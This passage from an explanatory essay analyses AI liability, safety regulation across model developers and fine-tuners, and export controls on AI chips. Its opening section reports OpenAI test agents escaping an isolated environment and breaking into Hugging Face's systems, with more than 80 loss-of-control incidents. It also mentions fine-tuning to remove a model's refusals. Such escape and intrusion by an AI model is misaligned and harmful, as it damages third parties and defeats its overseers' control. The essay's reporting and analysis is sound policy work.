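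### One developer as the defendant

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

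OpenAI trained the models, designed the test and was responsible for monitoring it, so the state does not have to argue about components or who modified what. The state named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and left room to add others it cannot yet name. It did not name any company that rents computing power to OpenAI.

The state's claims also differ from Garcia's. The state alleges unfair business practices, including misleading the public about safety, and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. If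 a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled.

An order that changes how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm from AI: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Garcia's suit could bring compensation, whereas California mainly wants prevention, which a court can order only from someone able to carry it out. OpenAI could do so alone. If one firm had trained the models and an unrelated laboratory had tested them, each could have blamed the other, and the court might have needed to give them separate orders.

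OpenAI has not accepted California's accusations. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). At least eight other states were already suing over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. Florida's suit includes claims for negligence and strict liability (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). OpenAI can dispute those claims on many grounds, but it cannot say that another company made ChatGPT.

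### A fine-tuner that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. Suppose a fine-tuner with $20 million of assets adapts a large developer's model, and the product has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The fine-tuner could spend $2 million on testing that would reduce the chance to 1%. Testing is worthwhile for society because it would reduce the expected harm by 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. But the fine-tuner can lose at most its $20 million, so testing would reduce its expected losses by only 1% of that, or $200,000. It would do better financially to skip the testing and risk bankruptcy.

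Suppose also that the developer could spend $3 million on safeguards that survive fine-tuning and reduce the chance of harm by half a percentage point, which would be worth $5 million to society. The table shows what each firm would pay after an accident and how much its own precaution would save it in expected damages.

| Who is liable | Fine-tuner pays | Developer pays | Victims go without | Fine-tuner saves by testing | Developer saves by adding safeguards |
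|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fine-tuner | $20 million | nothing | $980 million | $0.2 million | nothing |
| Each for its own share (fine-tuner 70%, developer 30%) | $20 million | $300 million | $680 million | $0.2 million | $1.5 million |
| Both, jointly | $20 million | $980 million | nothing | $0.2 million | $4.9 million |
| Only the developer | nothing | $1 billion | nothing | nothing | $5 million |
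| Only the fine-tuner, with compulsory insurance | $1 billion, through its insurer | nothing | nothing | up to $10 million | nothing |

Joint liability compensates the victims and makes the developer's safeguards worth buying. The fine-tuner still has almost no reason of its own to test, but the developer has a reason to get it to test, because that would reduce the developer's expected damages by $9.8 million. The developer would be willing to cover the $2 million cost of testing or refuse to supply customers that do not test. This works only if the two firms have a contract, and a developer that publishes open weights may not know that the fine-tuner exists.

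The last two rows show channelling, in which the law makes one firm liable for everything and protects the rest. International nuclear conventions channel liability to the operator of a power station and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. Victims know whom to sue, and suppliers of reactor parts do not each need to insure against the same accident. In AI, the nearest equivalent of the operator is the firm that deploys the product, which may be the smallest in the chain.

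Compulsory insurance gives a small firm the right incentive to test only if the insurer can check the testing and lower the premium accordingly. At a 2% risk, even a fair premium would be $20 million, which is everything the fine-tuner has. Testing would reduce it to $10 million, still half the firm's assets. The requirement would drive many small firms out of business, which may be the right result for a product whose risks cost more than it earns.

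The figures are invented, and many firms that fine-tune models are not poor. Thomson Reuters, for example, could pay far more than $20 million. But agents now make fine-tuning cheap, so a firm with few assets can easily sell a capable model.

### Indemnities and insurance

Companies can rearrange these costs by contract, for example through an indemnity, which is a promise by one firm to cover another's losses from a lawsuit. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' contract terms, reproduces a clause in which Anthropic promises to defend customers if a third party claims that their paid use of its services, or the resulting output, violates intellectual property rights. The promise also covers claims about the data used to train Anthropic's models, which makes sense because Anthropic, not its customers, chose that data. The clause does not cover injuries, so a company whose Claude-based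 product harmed a patient would need a separate indemnity or its own insurance.

An indemnity covers losses only up to what the firm giving it can pay. In the example, the developer could make the fine-tuner promise to reimburse all of the developer's losses, but the developer would recover no more than $20 million. The victim can still sue the developer, because a contract between two firms does not take away a third person's claim.

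Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Anthropic also said its current policies may not provide "sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Companies list nearly every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But it suggests that a legal duty to insure against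 one might be impossible to meet.

Insurers could still face concentrated risk if the industry split into layers. Suppose one insurer covers 100 firms that fine-tune models, and each firm has a 1% chance of a major claim in a year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer can expect about one a year and can plan for a few more. If all 100 firms use the same base model and the claims would come from a flaw in that model, the insurer has a 1% chance of 100 claims at once. The average cost is the same, but the insurer has to hold far more money in reserve.

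A large enough accident would make the developer judgment-proof too. In a $1 trillion catastrophe, Anthropic's $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments would pay victims about 13 cents on the dollar, even if Google, Amazon and its other creditors claimed nothing. Liability can therefore discourage accidents that cost a developer billions, but for much larger ones the developer has the same weak incentive as the fine-tuner in the example. This is the best argument for safety rules that apply before an accident.

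### Whether the model's maker should pay

Besides the developer's ability to pay, supporters of upstream liability can argue that a developer can often correct a fault once for everybody. If 1,000 applications share a flaw and each spends $100,000 finding and patching it, the total is $100 million, and some will still miss it. Sometimes only the developer can make the repair, as with Brown's voice model that dropped the word "no". Upstream liability also makes it harder to avoid paying by putting the risky work in a company with few assets, which is roughly what Garcia accused Google and the founders of doing.

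Opponents reply that a developer should not pay for harm it could neither foresee nor prevent. Once its weights are public, it cannot stop a stranger from training away the safeguards, or charge for the risk. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that current law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use, although it changes what a model can do. Zhang would base fine-tuners' liability on their control over those capabilities. They would owe a duty of care throughout fine-tuning, be separately responsible for their data, and have to disclose risks and keep records. They would also be liable for new capabilities that a reasonable firm would have foreseen. The proposal would assign blame sensibly, but a victim owed $1 billion by a fine-tuner with $20 million would still go mostly unpaid.

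Mozilla (2025) takes a position between the two. It proposes that firms along the chain share liability where a claimant can show fault, that claimants get easier access to evidence and a lighter burden of proof, and that courts and regulators apply stricter rules in some cases. A developer that had tested its model for foreseeable misuse would then usually owe nothing for harm caused by a stranger's reckless fine-tuning, but the victims would bear most of the loss if the fine-tuner could not pay.

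Much of the disagreement is about how much influence the developer has over the fine-tuner. When a customer tunes a closed model through an API, the developer can set conditions, examine the results and cut the customer off. Joint liability suits that arrangement, and the developer can include the expected cost in its price. A developer that releases open weights can act only before release, so the case for making it pay is strongest when the harm came from a danger it could have found by then. Neither rule settles how much effort each firm will make to prevent harm when it expects the other to act. Game theorists have tried to model this.

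The choice of who is liable would also affect whether the industry splits. Making developers jointly liable for every fine-tune would give them a reason to do the fine-tuning themselves or allow it only on their own machines. Alibaba or Moonshot might stop publishing the weights that independent firms build on. Making only the fine-tuner liable would encourage developers to leave fine-tuning to others, because a developer could sell its model to a thinly funded firm that would be liable for damages it could never pay.

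## Whether safety duties should fall on the model maker or the adapter

Liability applies after somebody is hurt. A regulator can instead require a minimum level of safety before a product goes on sale. In a split industry, the regulator has to decide which firm must meet that requirement. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) showed with game theory that a modest rule on only the firm that adapts a model can make the product less safe, even though that firm seems the natural choice because it knows how people will use the product.

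In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares model makers to food suppliers and adapters to restaurants. If the law required restaurants to inspect every ingredient but placed no duties on their suppliers, the suppliers could relax their own checks. Diners might then get worse food, even though the restaurants were doing more work.

### Two firms and one level of safety

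The game has a developer, which makes a general model, and a specialist, which adapts it to one field. The developer brings the model's safety up to a level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. A safer product earns more, so revenue is r times β₁. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue and the specialist receives the rest. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, multiplied by c₀ for the developer and c₁ for the specialist, so each further improvement costs more than the last. The payoffs are:

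- Developer: U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose r is 2, both costs are 1 and, to simplify the arithmetic, the firms split the revenue equally. The developer then earns β₁ − β₀², and the specialist earns β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)². In the paper, the firms instead bargain over the split after the regulator announces its rules and before either invests.

The specialist moves last, so the calculation starts with its choice. Each extra unit of safety brings it 1 in revenue. If it has already added an amount s, the next unit costs about 2s, so it stops at s = 0.5 whatever the developer did. The developer can predict this, so it knows that each unit it adds raises final safety by one unit. That is also worth 1 to it, so it stops at 0.5 too. Final safety is 1.0, and each firm earns 1.0 in revenue minus 0.25 in costs, or 0.75.

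### A floor under the specialist

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.9. The firms already reach 1.0, but the rule changes what happens if the developer does no safety work. Without the rule, the specialist would stop at 0.5 and the developer would earn only 0.5, less than its usual 0.75. With the rule, the specialist has to continue to 0.9. It still earns 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, which is better than leaving the market with nothing. The developer earns 0.9 and spends nothing, so it stops investing, and safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

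Any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 has this effect, because a developer that does nothing earns an amount equal to the floor. The loss is greatest just above 0.75, where the rule removes almost a quarter of the product's safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some floor backfires whenever the two firms share the revenue. The harmful range narrows as the specialist's share of the revenue grows. If the developer received a fifth of the revenue, only floors between 0.9 and 1.0 would backfire.

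Letting the firms bargain does not solve the problem. If they chose the revenue split that maximised their combined earnings under the 0.9 floor, the developer would take about 89% and do half the safety work, and the product would still reach only 0.9. In the paper's simulations, backfiring also occurred under other standard models of bargaining.

A strict floor raises safety. If the specialist had to reach 1.2, the developer would add about 0.10, just enough to keep the specialist from quitting, and would earn about 1.19 while the specialist earned nothing. The danger is a floor set below the level the firms would have reached without it, which a regulator cannot observe. A strict floor can also become weak over time. A floor of 1.1 is strict in this example, but if customers came to value safety more and r rose to 2.4, the firms would reach 1.2 without a rule, and the same floor would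 lower safety to 1.1.

### Floors under both firms

Suppose the regulator instead requires 0.55 from the developer and 1.1 from the finished product. The developer would rather do less, so it does exactly 0.55. The specialist would rather add only 0.5, for a total of 1.05, but the 1.1 requirement makes it add 0.55. Each firm earns 1.1 − 0.55² = 0.7975, which is more than the 0.75 it earned without rules.

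| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Specialist must reach 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 | just under 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Developer must reach 0.55 and specialist 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

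The firms could not get this result by promising each other to do more. Once the developer had done its 0.55, the specialist would earn slightly more by stopping at 1.05 than by keeping its word. The developer would then earn 0.7475, less than without the deal, so it would not do the extra work. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma and describe regulation as a commitment device, because it guarantees each firm that the other will do its part.

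The gains here are small because the floors are barely above what the firms already did. The best pair of floors for both firms is 1.0 and 2.0, which doubles safety and gives each firm a payoff of 1.0. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. Neither firm in the model has rivals, so the model cannot rule out regulatory capture, which Sacks suspected was behind Amodei's plan.

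### How well the assumptions hold

In the model, the specialist can only add to the developer's safety. Real adapters can also reduce it, since recent research finds that fine-tuning can weaken an AI model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. If adaptation destroyed half of the developer's safety work, the developer would get half the return on it. Without rules, it would then invest 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the product's safety would reach only 0.625. A floor on the developer would also add half as much to final safety. If adaptation destroyed all of the developer's work, that floor would achieve nothing, and a floor on the specialist could not backfire because the developer would have no safety work to withdraw.

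Safety also cannot be reduced to one number, because work by one firm cannot always replace work by the other. In Laufer's example of software that summarises doctors' notes, the base model's developer cannot foresee every clinical use, and the software company cannot easily find flaws it has inherited. When the paper adds performance as a second quality, a rule on the specialist alone leads the developer to put all its effort into performance and leave safety to the specialist. Across 49,686 simulated games of this kind, backfiring appeared when the specialist's floor was just below the level the firms would have reached without rules.

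The model assumes full compliance. In the example with a 0.9 floor, the specialist earns 0.09 by complying and would earn 0.25 by ignoring the rule and stopping at 0.5, so it complies only if it expects a penalty of more than 0.16. Poor enforcement makes the outcome worse over a wide range of expected compliance. If the developer thinks the specialist is equally likely to comply or cheat, it invests 0.25, and the product reaches 0.9 if the specialist complies or 0.75 if it cheats. The developer goes back to investing 0.5 only when it puts the chance of compliance below 40%, and the rule then does no harm because nobody relies on it.

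Most developers supply many adapters. In one of Laufer and colleagues' examples, a developer supplies three specialists, and a rule that applies only to the specialists lowers safety in two of the three fields and in total. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one provider and several competing downstream firms and found that a minimum standard for those firms never reduced the provider's safety work. Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues using a simple cost function and not modelling competition and bargaining directly.

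When the firms set the price seems to matter at least as much. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after doing its safety work. A firm that has to meet a standard will pay more for a model that needs less correction, so the provider loses money if it does less safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on how to split revenue beforehand, so the developer's share stays the same however much work it leaves to the specialist. Buying API access with the option to switch suppliers is closer to Tsoy's model, while a long revenue-sharing deal is closer to Laufer's. Developers that give away open weights and take no share of the adapter's revenue fit neither case. With no income from the product to protect, they would do no safety work in Laufer and colleagues' model, with or without a rule.

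Tsoy still finds that the provider may do too little, because it collects only part of what its work saves its customers. Suppose $6 million of extra safety training would save ten customers $1 million each, and the provider could recover half of those savings through higher fees. It would decline to do the work because it would get back only $5 million, even though the work would produce a net gain of $4 million. A subsidy or a standard for the provider could fix this, but a very strict standard could make firms give up on AI or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday failures such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

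Neither firm in Laufer and colleagues' model pays damages. Suppose the developer also saved 1 in damages for each unit of final safety. It would invest 1.0 instead of 0.5, and safety without rules would rise to 1.5. A floor of 0.9 on the specialist would then be harmless, but a floor of 1.4 would still backfire, because the developer could rely on the specialist to prevent accidents it would otherwise pay for. A court would remove much of that temptation if it considered how careful the developer had been, but not if it imposed liability for the outcome alone, like the strict liability in Europe's new product rules.

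### What the next firm in the chain doesn't know

In the model, the specialist can see exactly how safe the base model is. If the developer claimed a safety level of 0.55 but had reached only 0.40, a specialist that trusted the claim would add 0.55 to meet the required 1.1 and unknowingly sell a product at 0.95. A duty on the adapter therefore works only if the developer's information is accurate.

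Hopkins and colleagues studied how information degrades as firms pass it on. They imagine an employer that uses a hiring tool and has to explain its decisions. The tool relies on other companies' software to read CVs and reference letters. A common way to explain a model's decision is to change the input slightly many times, see how the output changes, and fit a simple approximation to the results. This can take thousands of queries, which would be expensive to run on every supplier's model. So each firm explains its own model, and the last firm in the chain combines the explanations.

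Every explanation contains some error, and combining explanations multiplies it. Hopkins and colleagues prove that the worst-case error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. If each hand-over doubled the error, three hand-overs would make it eight times as large. The researchers then simulated chains of small neural networks and compared the combined explanations with ones calculated by querying the whole system. The two generally differed more as the chains grew longer and as each model drew on more suppliers.

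The error would matter to a rejected applicant. In the researchers' tests, people who followed the combined explanation had to change more to reverse a decision, because it pointed them in a slightly wrong direction. The study used small networks trained on artificial data and tested one type of explanation, so it does not measure how much accuracy a safety report loses as it moves from Moonshot to Cursor. But a report that summarises another company's summary has the same weakness. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that a law requiring explanations should either limit the length of the chain or demand more accuracy from suppliers as the chain grows.

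They also tested whether a property built into a base model survives adaptation. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to recognise land birds and water birds, aiming to treat pictures fairly whatever the background. Some base models had a fairness requirement built in, and the researchers then fine-tuned them with separate requirements. The fine-tuned models did not always keep the original property, and the stronger the original requirement, the less accurate they were at a given level of fairness. A rule on the developer can therefore burden every adapter without guaranteeing that users benefit.

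### Three options for adapters

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out what a government could do about firms that modify other companies' models. It assumes that the government will regulate the base models' developers anyway, so the options it considers are additions to those rules.

A regulator could place safety duties directly on adapters. They might have to register, test the modified model, update its documentation, replace any safeguards they had removed and report incidents. The regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without going through the original developer. But the number of firms would make these duties hard to enforce. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Compliance would be hardest for small firms, some of which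 would leave the market or ignore the rules, and the regulator would have to find those that ignored them. An adapter may also be unable to comply, particularly if it reaches the model only through an API or does not know that it has damaged a safeguard.

The government could instead make the original developers responsible for foreseeable modifications. Developers might have to test how fine-tuning changes the model, vet customers, monitor their fine-tuning and cut off those who break the terms. They could also leave a safety margin, so that the model stayed acceptable after an ordinary amount of adaptation. These duties would fall on few companies, and several already do some of this work. But a developer worried about penalties may ban useful modifications or keep large amounts of customers' data to monitor them. It could also move a forbidden kind of fine-tuning into a subsidiary that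 the rules do not cover. Many of these duties are impractical for models with open weights.

The cheapest option is to add no new duties, but to publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing injury law applies to adapters. Courts can deal with dangers that no rule anticipated, and they act only on harm that has happened. However, firms can ignore the guidance, victims may struggle to prove which firm was careless, the law develops slowly, and a fine-tuner with few assets has little to lose from a lawsuit.

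Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now and duties on developers whenever a government regulates them. They would add duties for adapters only if harm from modified models continued. They admit that confirmed cases of such harm are scarce, partly because it is hard to show that a modification caused it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a rule on the developer alone raises safety, but that result depends on adapters never undoing the developer's work.

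Williams and colleagues sketch a test for adapters based on what the firm did to the model. The test would apply only if the original model was already regulated. The adapter would have duties if it had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had another reason to think it had raised the risk to an unacceptable level. It would have to register and then show either that the risk had not risen that far or that it had dealt with the increase. It could do this, for example, by showing that the developer's original safety case (the documented argument that the model is safe enough) still held.

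This seems a better basis for a duty than the EU's one-third test, which depends on how much computing the adapter used. A firm that trained a model on 60 million tokens to stop it refusing requests would fall far below the EU's threshold, but this duty would cover it because it knew it was removing a safeguard. The duty would also make the assumption in Laufer and colleagues' model more realistic. If adapters must not undo the developer's safeguards, a minimum safety standard for the developer also protects the final product. Each firm would then have a duty suited to what it can control, and neither could leave all the safety work to the other.

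The test does not cover a firm that weakens a safeguard unknowingly, and such a firm may have no reason to suspect a problem unless it tests the model. Requiring a short standard set of tests after any fine-tuning of a regulated model would narrow this gap, and the developer could supply the tests with the model. Firms that remove safeguards on purpose are harder to reach, because they are the least likely to register. If they work from open weights, the regulator would need help from the companies that host their models or rent them computing power.

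## Foundries and cloud operators as checkpoints

A firm that strips the safeguards from a model is unlikely to register with a regulator, but it still needs chips, and few companies make advanced ones. Governments have therefore begun to use chipmakers and compute providers as checkpoints for customers that regulators cannot reach directly. The main test so far is American export controls, which aim to keep the most advanced AI chips from China. Two cases show that the controls are hard to enforce when a buyer may be supplying or helping a restricted company. The foundry TSMC made chips for a designer called Sophgo, and one turned up in a processor made by Huawei, which TSMC was not allowed to supply. Some of Nvidia's chips went to Megaspeed, a data-centre firm in Singapore that American officials suspect of helping Chinese companies get round the controls.

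### The Sophgo chip in Huawei's processor

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made chip inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when US rules began to cover chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology. TSMC alerted the US government. Reuters reported that the chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, and that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo.

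The match between the two chips is the firmest fact in the case, while how the chip got from one company to the other is still only alleged. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei and had obeyed the law. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Sophgo to its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive controlled goods, but officials can do that without a trial if they see a risk. Outside researchers estimate that Huawei obtained two to three million of the chips. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, because the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the sales. Commerce does not appear to have announced a penalty since.

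TSMC could have noticed that a company with Sophgo's background was ordering a powerful chip in very large numbers. But a layout file doesn't show who will buy the finished processor, and TSMC told shareholders in 2025 that a foundry's place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about final use. TSMC also had a commercial reason not to press its customers about their buyers. Designers trust it with their secrets because it has no products of its own, and a foundry that asks such questions risks some of that trust.

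### Presuming that a chip is for AI

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires a foundry to presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process is a restricted data-centre chip. Unless the foundry can overcome that presumption, it needs a licence to send the chip anywhere the controls apply, including China.

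There were originally three ways to overcome it. First, the designer could be approved by the bureau, or count as authorized because it was based in Taiwan or an allied country and had no Chinese parent. Second, the foundry could package the chip itself outside China (packaging encloses one or more chips in a finished part) and confirm that the finished part had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Third, a packaging company on the bureau's approved list could confirm the count. Under this third option, the limit rises after 2026 for parts without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need.

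A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying its area by the transistor density of the process. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip of 250 square millimetres has 25 billion and would pass, but a package containing two of these chips has 50 billion and would fail. The rule counts the whole package because a customer could otherwise order an AI processor in halves.

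The foundry now has to check a chip's size, its memory, who packages it and where the designer is based, all of which it can discover, rather than work out who will use the chip. An order like Sophgo's would probably have needed a licence, since Sophgo is Chinese and the part was for a large AI processor. But a front company could respond by setting up in an allied country. The government tightened the rule in November 2026. Some of the ways to overcome the presumption now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the changes, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

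### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into servers that data centres rent out. Megaspeed bought servers from suppliers including Aivres Systems, a Californian manufacturer with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023. Megaspeed then signed computing contracts with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. On that route, three companies stood between Nvidia and whoever used the chips.

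These details come from internal documents that Reuters reviewed. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, puts the contracts for Nvidia hardware at US$13.3 billion. The total in its headline is in Singapore dollars. One $1.52 billion order was for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At about $3.5 million each, these are probably racks of 72 chips, which would make nearly 32,000 chips. The documents do not name the end users or show whether Chinese companies used the machines remotely, and they do not show any hardware reaching China.

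One suspicion is that somebody smuggled restricted servers into China. Another is that the servers stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies used them over the internet, which American rules did not fully cover until November 2026. Contracts for computing capacity with an Alibaba subsidiary fit remote use better than smuggling.

According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), another Reuters report, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023, and American authorities began investigating it the following year. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site, and Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) adds that investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records the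 month before. The order of events suggests that Nvidia acted because the government was asking questions, although Nvidia may also have had its own doubts.

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 he had told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Between the two statements, the Justice Department charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into China. A June 2026 letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee, lists other alleged schemes, including one involving $510 million of servers.

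Huang did not admit that Nvidia knew about any of this. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company could stop smuggling alone. When a senator asked about firms that rent out Nvidia's chips, possibly to customers linked to China's military, he said of the final users, "obviously they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

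Nobody has found that Megaspeed broke the rules, and the company says its business is lawful. Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed and six people linked to it made false declarations when buying servers. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and Apex to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Alibaba calls Apex's listing a mistake and says Apex has never diverted chips.

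Much of the publicity concerns Jensen Huang's affair with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Some reports linked her to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has reached no conclusion. Jensen Huang says he never gave her confidential information. If he had a personal reason to trust Megaspeed, that would help explain a lapse at Nvidia, but smugglers and front companies have also got past suppliers with no such connection.

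### Why the supplier sees so little

Specialization has left a few very large suppliers, so a designer that TSMC drops has almost nowhere else to get the most advanced chips made. A government that wants to stop a company from getting such chips needs the cooperation of one or two suppliers.

The same specialization hides the end user. Designers could start using outside factories because a file of the chip's layout contained everything the factory needed, but that file doesn't include the chip's purpose or buyer. Each further sale removes more information. When Google rented out TPUs only through its own cloud, it knew where every chip was and who had rented it. Now that it also sells them to leasing companies, it depends on others for this information. An integrated chipmaker that sells through distributors can lose track of its products too, so specialization is not the only cause.

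Suppliers may also prefer not to know. Suppose a foundry makes a $500 million profit on a $1 billion order that might be for a forbidden customer. The maximum fine is $2 billion, so the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of being caught and fully fined is above one in four. Export law tries to address this by counting deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) reports that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused Huang of much the same thing after a closed interview on 1 December. Proving the accusation would require evidence of what Nvidia's staff suspected at the time and chose not to check.

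Nvidia now offers software called Fleet Intelligence, which helps verify the identity and location of chips after they are sold. It might have shown whether Megaspeed's servers had left Southeast Asia. Huang conceded that some customers and countries might refuse to use it. The software also would not show who was renting a chip that had stayed where it should be.

### What a compute provider can see

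A compute provider knows more than a chipmaker because it deals with its customer every day and runs the machines.

| Information | Can the provider normally see it? | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and source of payment | Yes, if it asks and checks | Rent through a subsidiary or reseller |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, because it bills for them | Divide the work among several providers |
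| Network pattern | Yes. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while answering users produces many small, separate jobs | Slow the run down or add decoy traffic, at a cost |
| Training data | Not normally | Encrypt it |
| Model weights | Not normally, unless the provider also hosts the model | Encrypt them |
| Purpose | No, apart from what the customer says | Lie |

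The provider can therefore often tell that a customer is training something large, but not whether the model is for drug discovery or cyberattacks. It could learn more by inspecting the work on its machines, but customers would object, and Apple's arrangement for Siri is meant to stop Google from doing so.

A duty to know customers would require the provider to verify each customer's identity before renting it many chips, find out who ultimately owns it, check the owners against blacklists and repeat the check when ownership changes. Banks do this to detect money laundering. A duty to report large training runs would go further, requiring the provider to add up each customer's use over months, estimate how much of it went on training and tell the government when the total passed a threshold. The provider can easily count chip-hours, but it would have to ask the customer how it had used them,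 because a developer can use the same chips for training in the morning and for answering users in the afternoon.

### Two American plans that never took effect

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would have had to collect names, addresses, sources of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and to report within 15 days any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

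President Biden's 2023 executive order provisionally defined such a model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that sat in a single data centre and could perform 10^20 operations a second. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, that cluster needs 100,000 chips. A developer with 50,000 such chips could have trained a model for any length of time without meeting the definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposal never became a final rule.

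The other plan, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, appeared in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, set quotas for many countries, and controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, some buyers would have had to certify that they would not transfer chips outside a list of 18 approved places, including by renting out access to them.

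For the largest shipments, the bureau wanted that certificate before the first export. It measured shipments by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold of 253 million TPP equaled about 16,000 H100s.

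SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, objected that the rule covered mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. SIA's members had a financial interest in objecting because they sell those products, but some of America's allies also complained. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

### The law since November 2026

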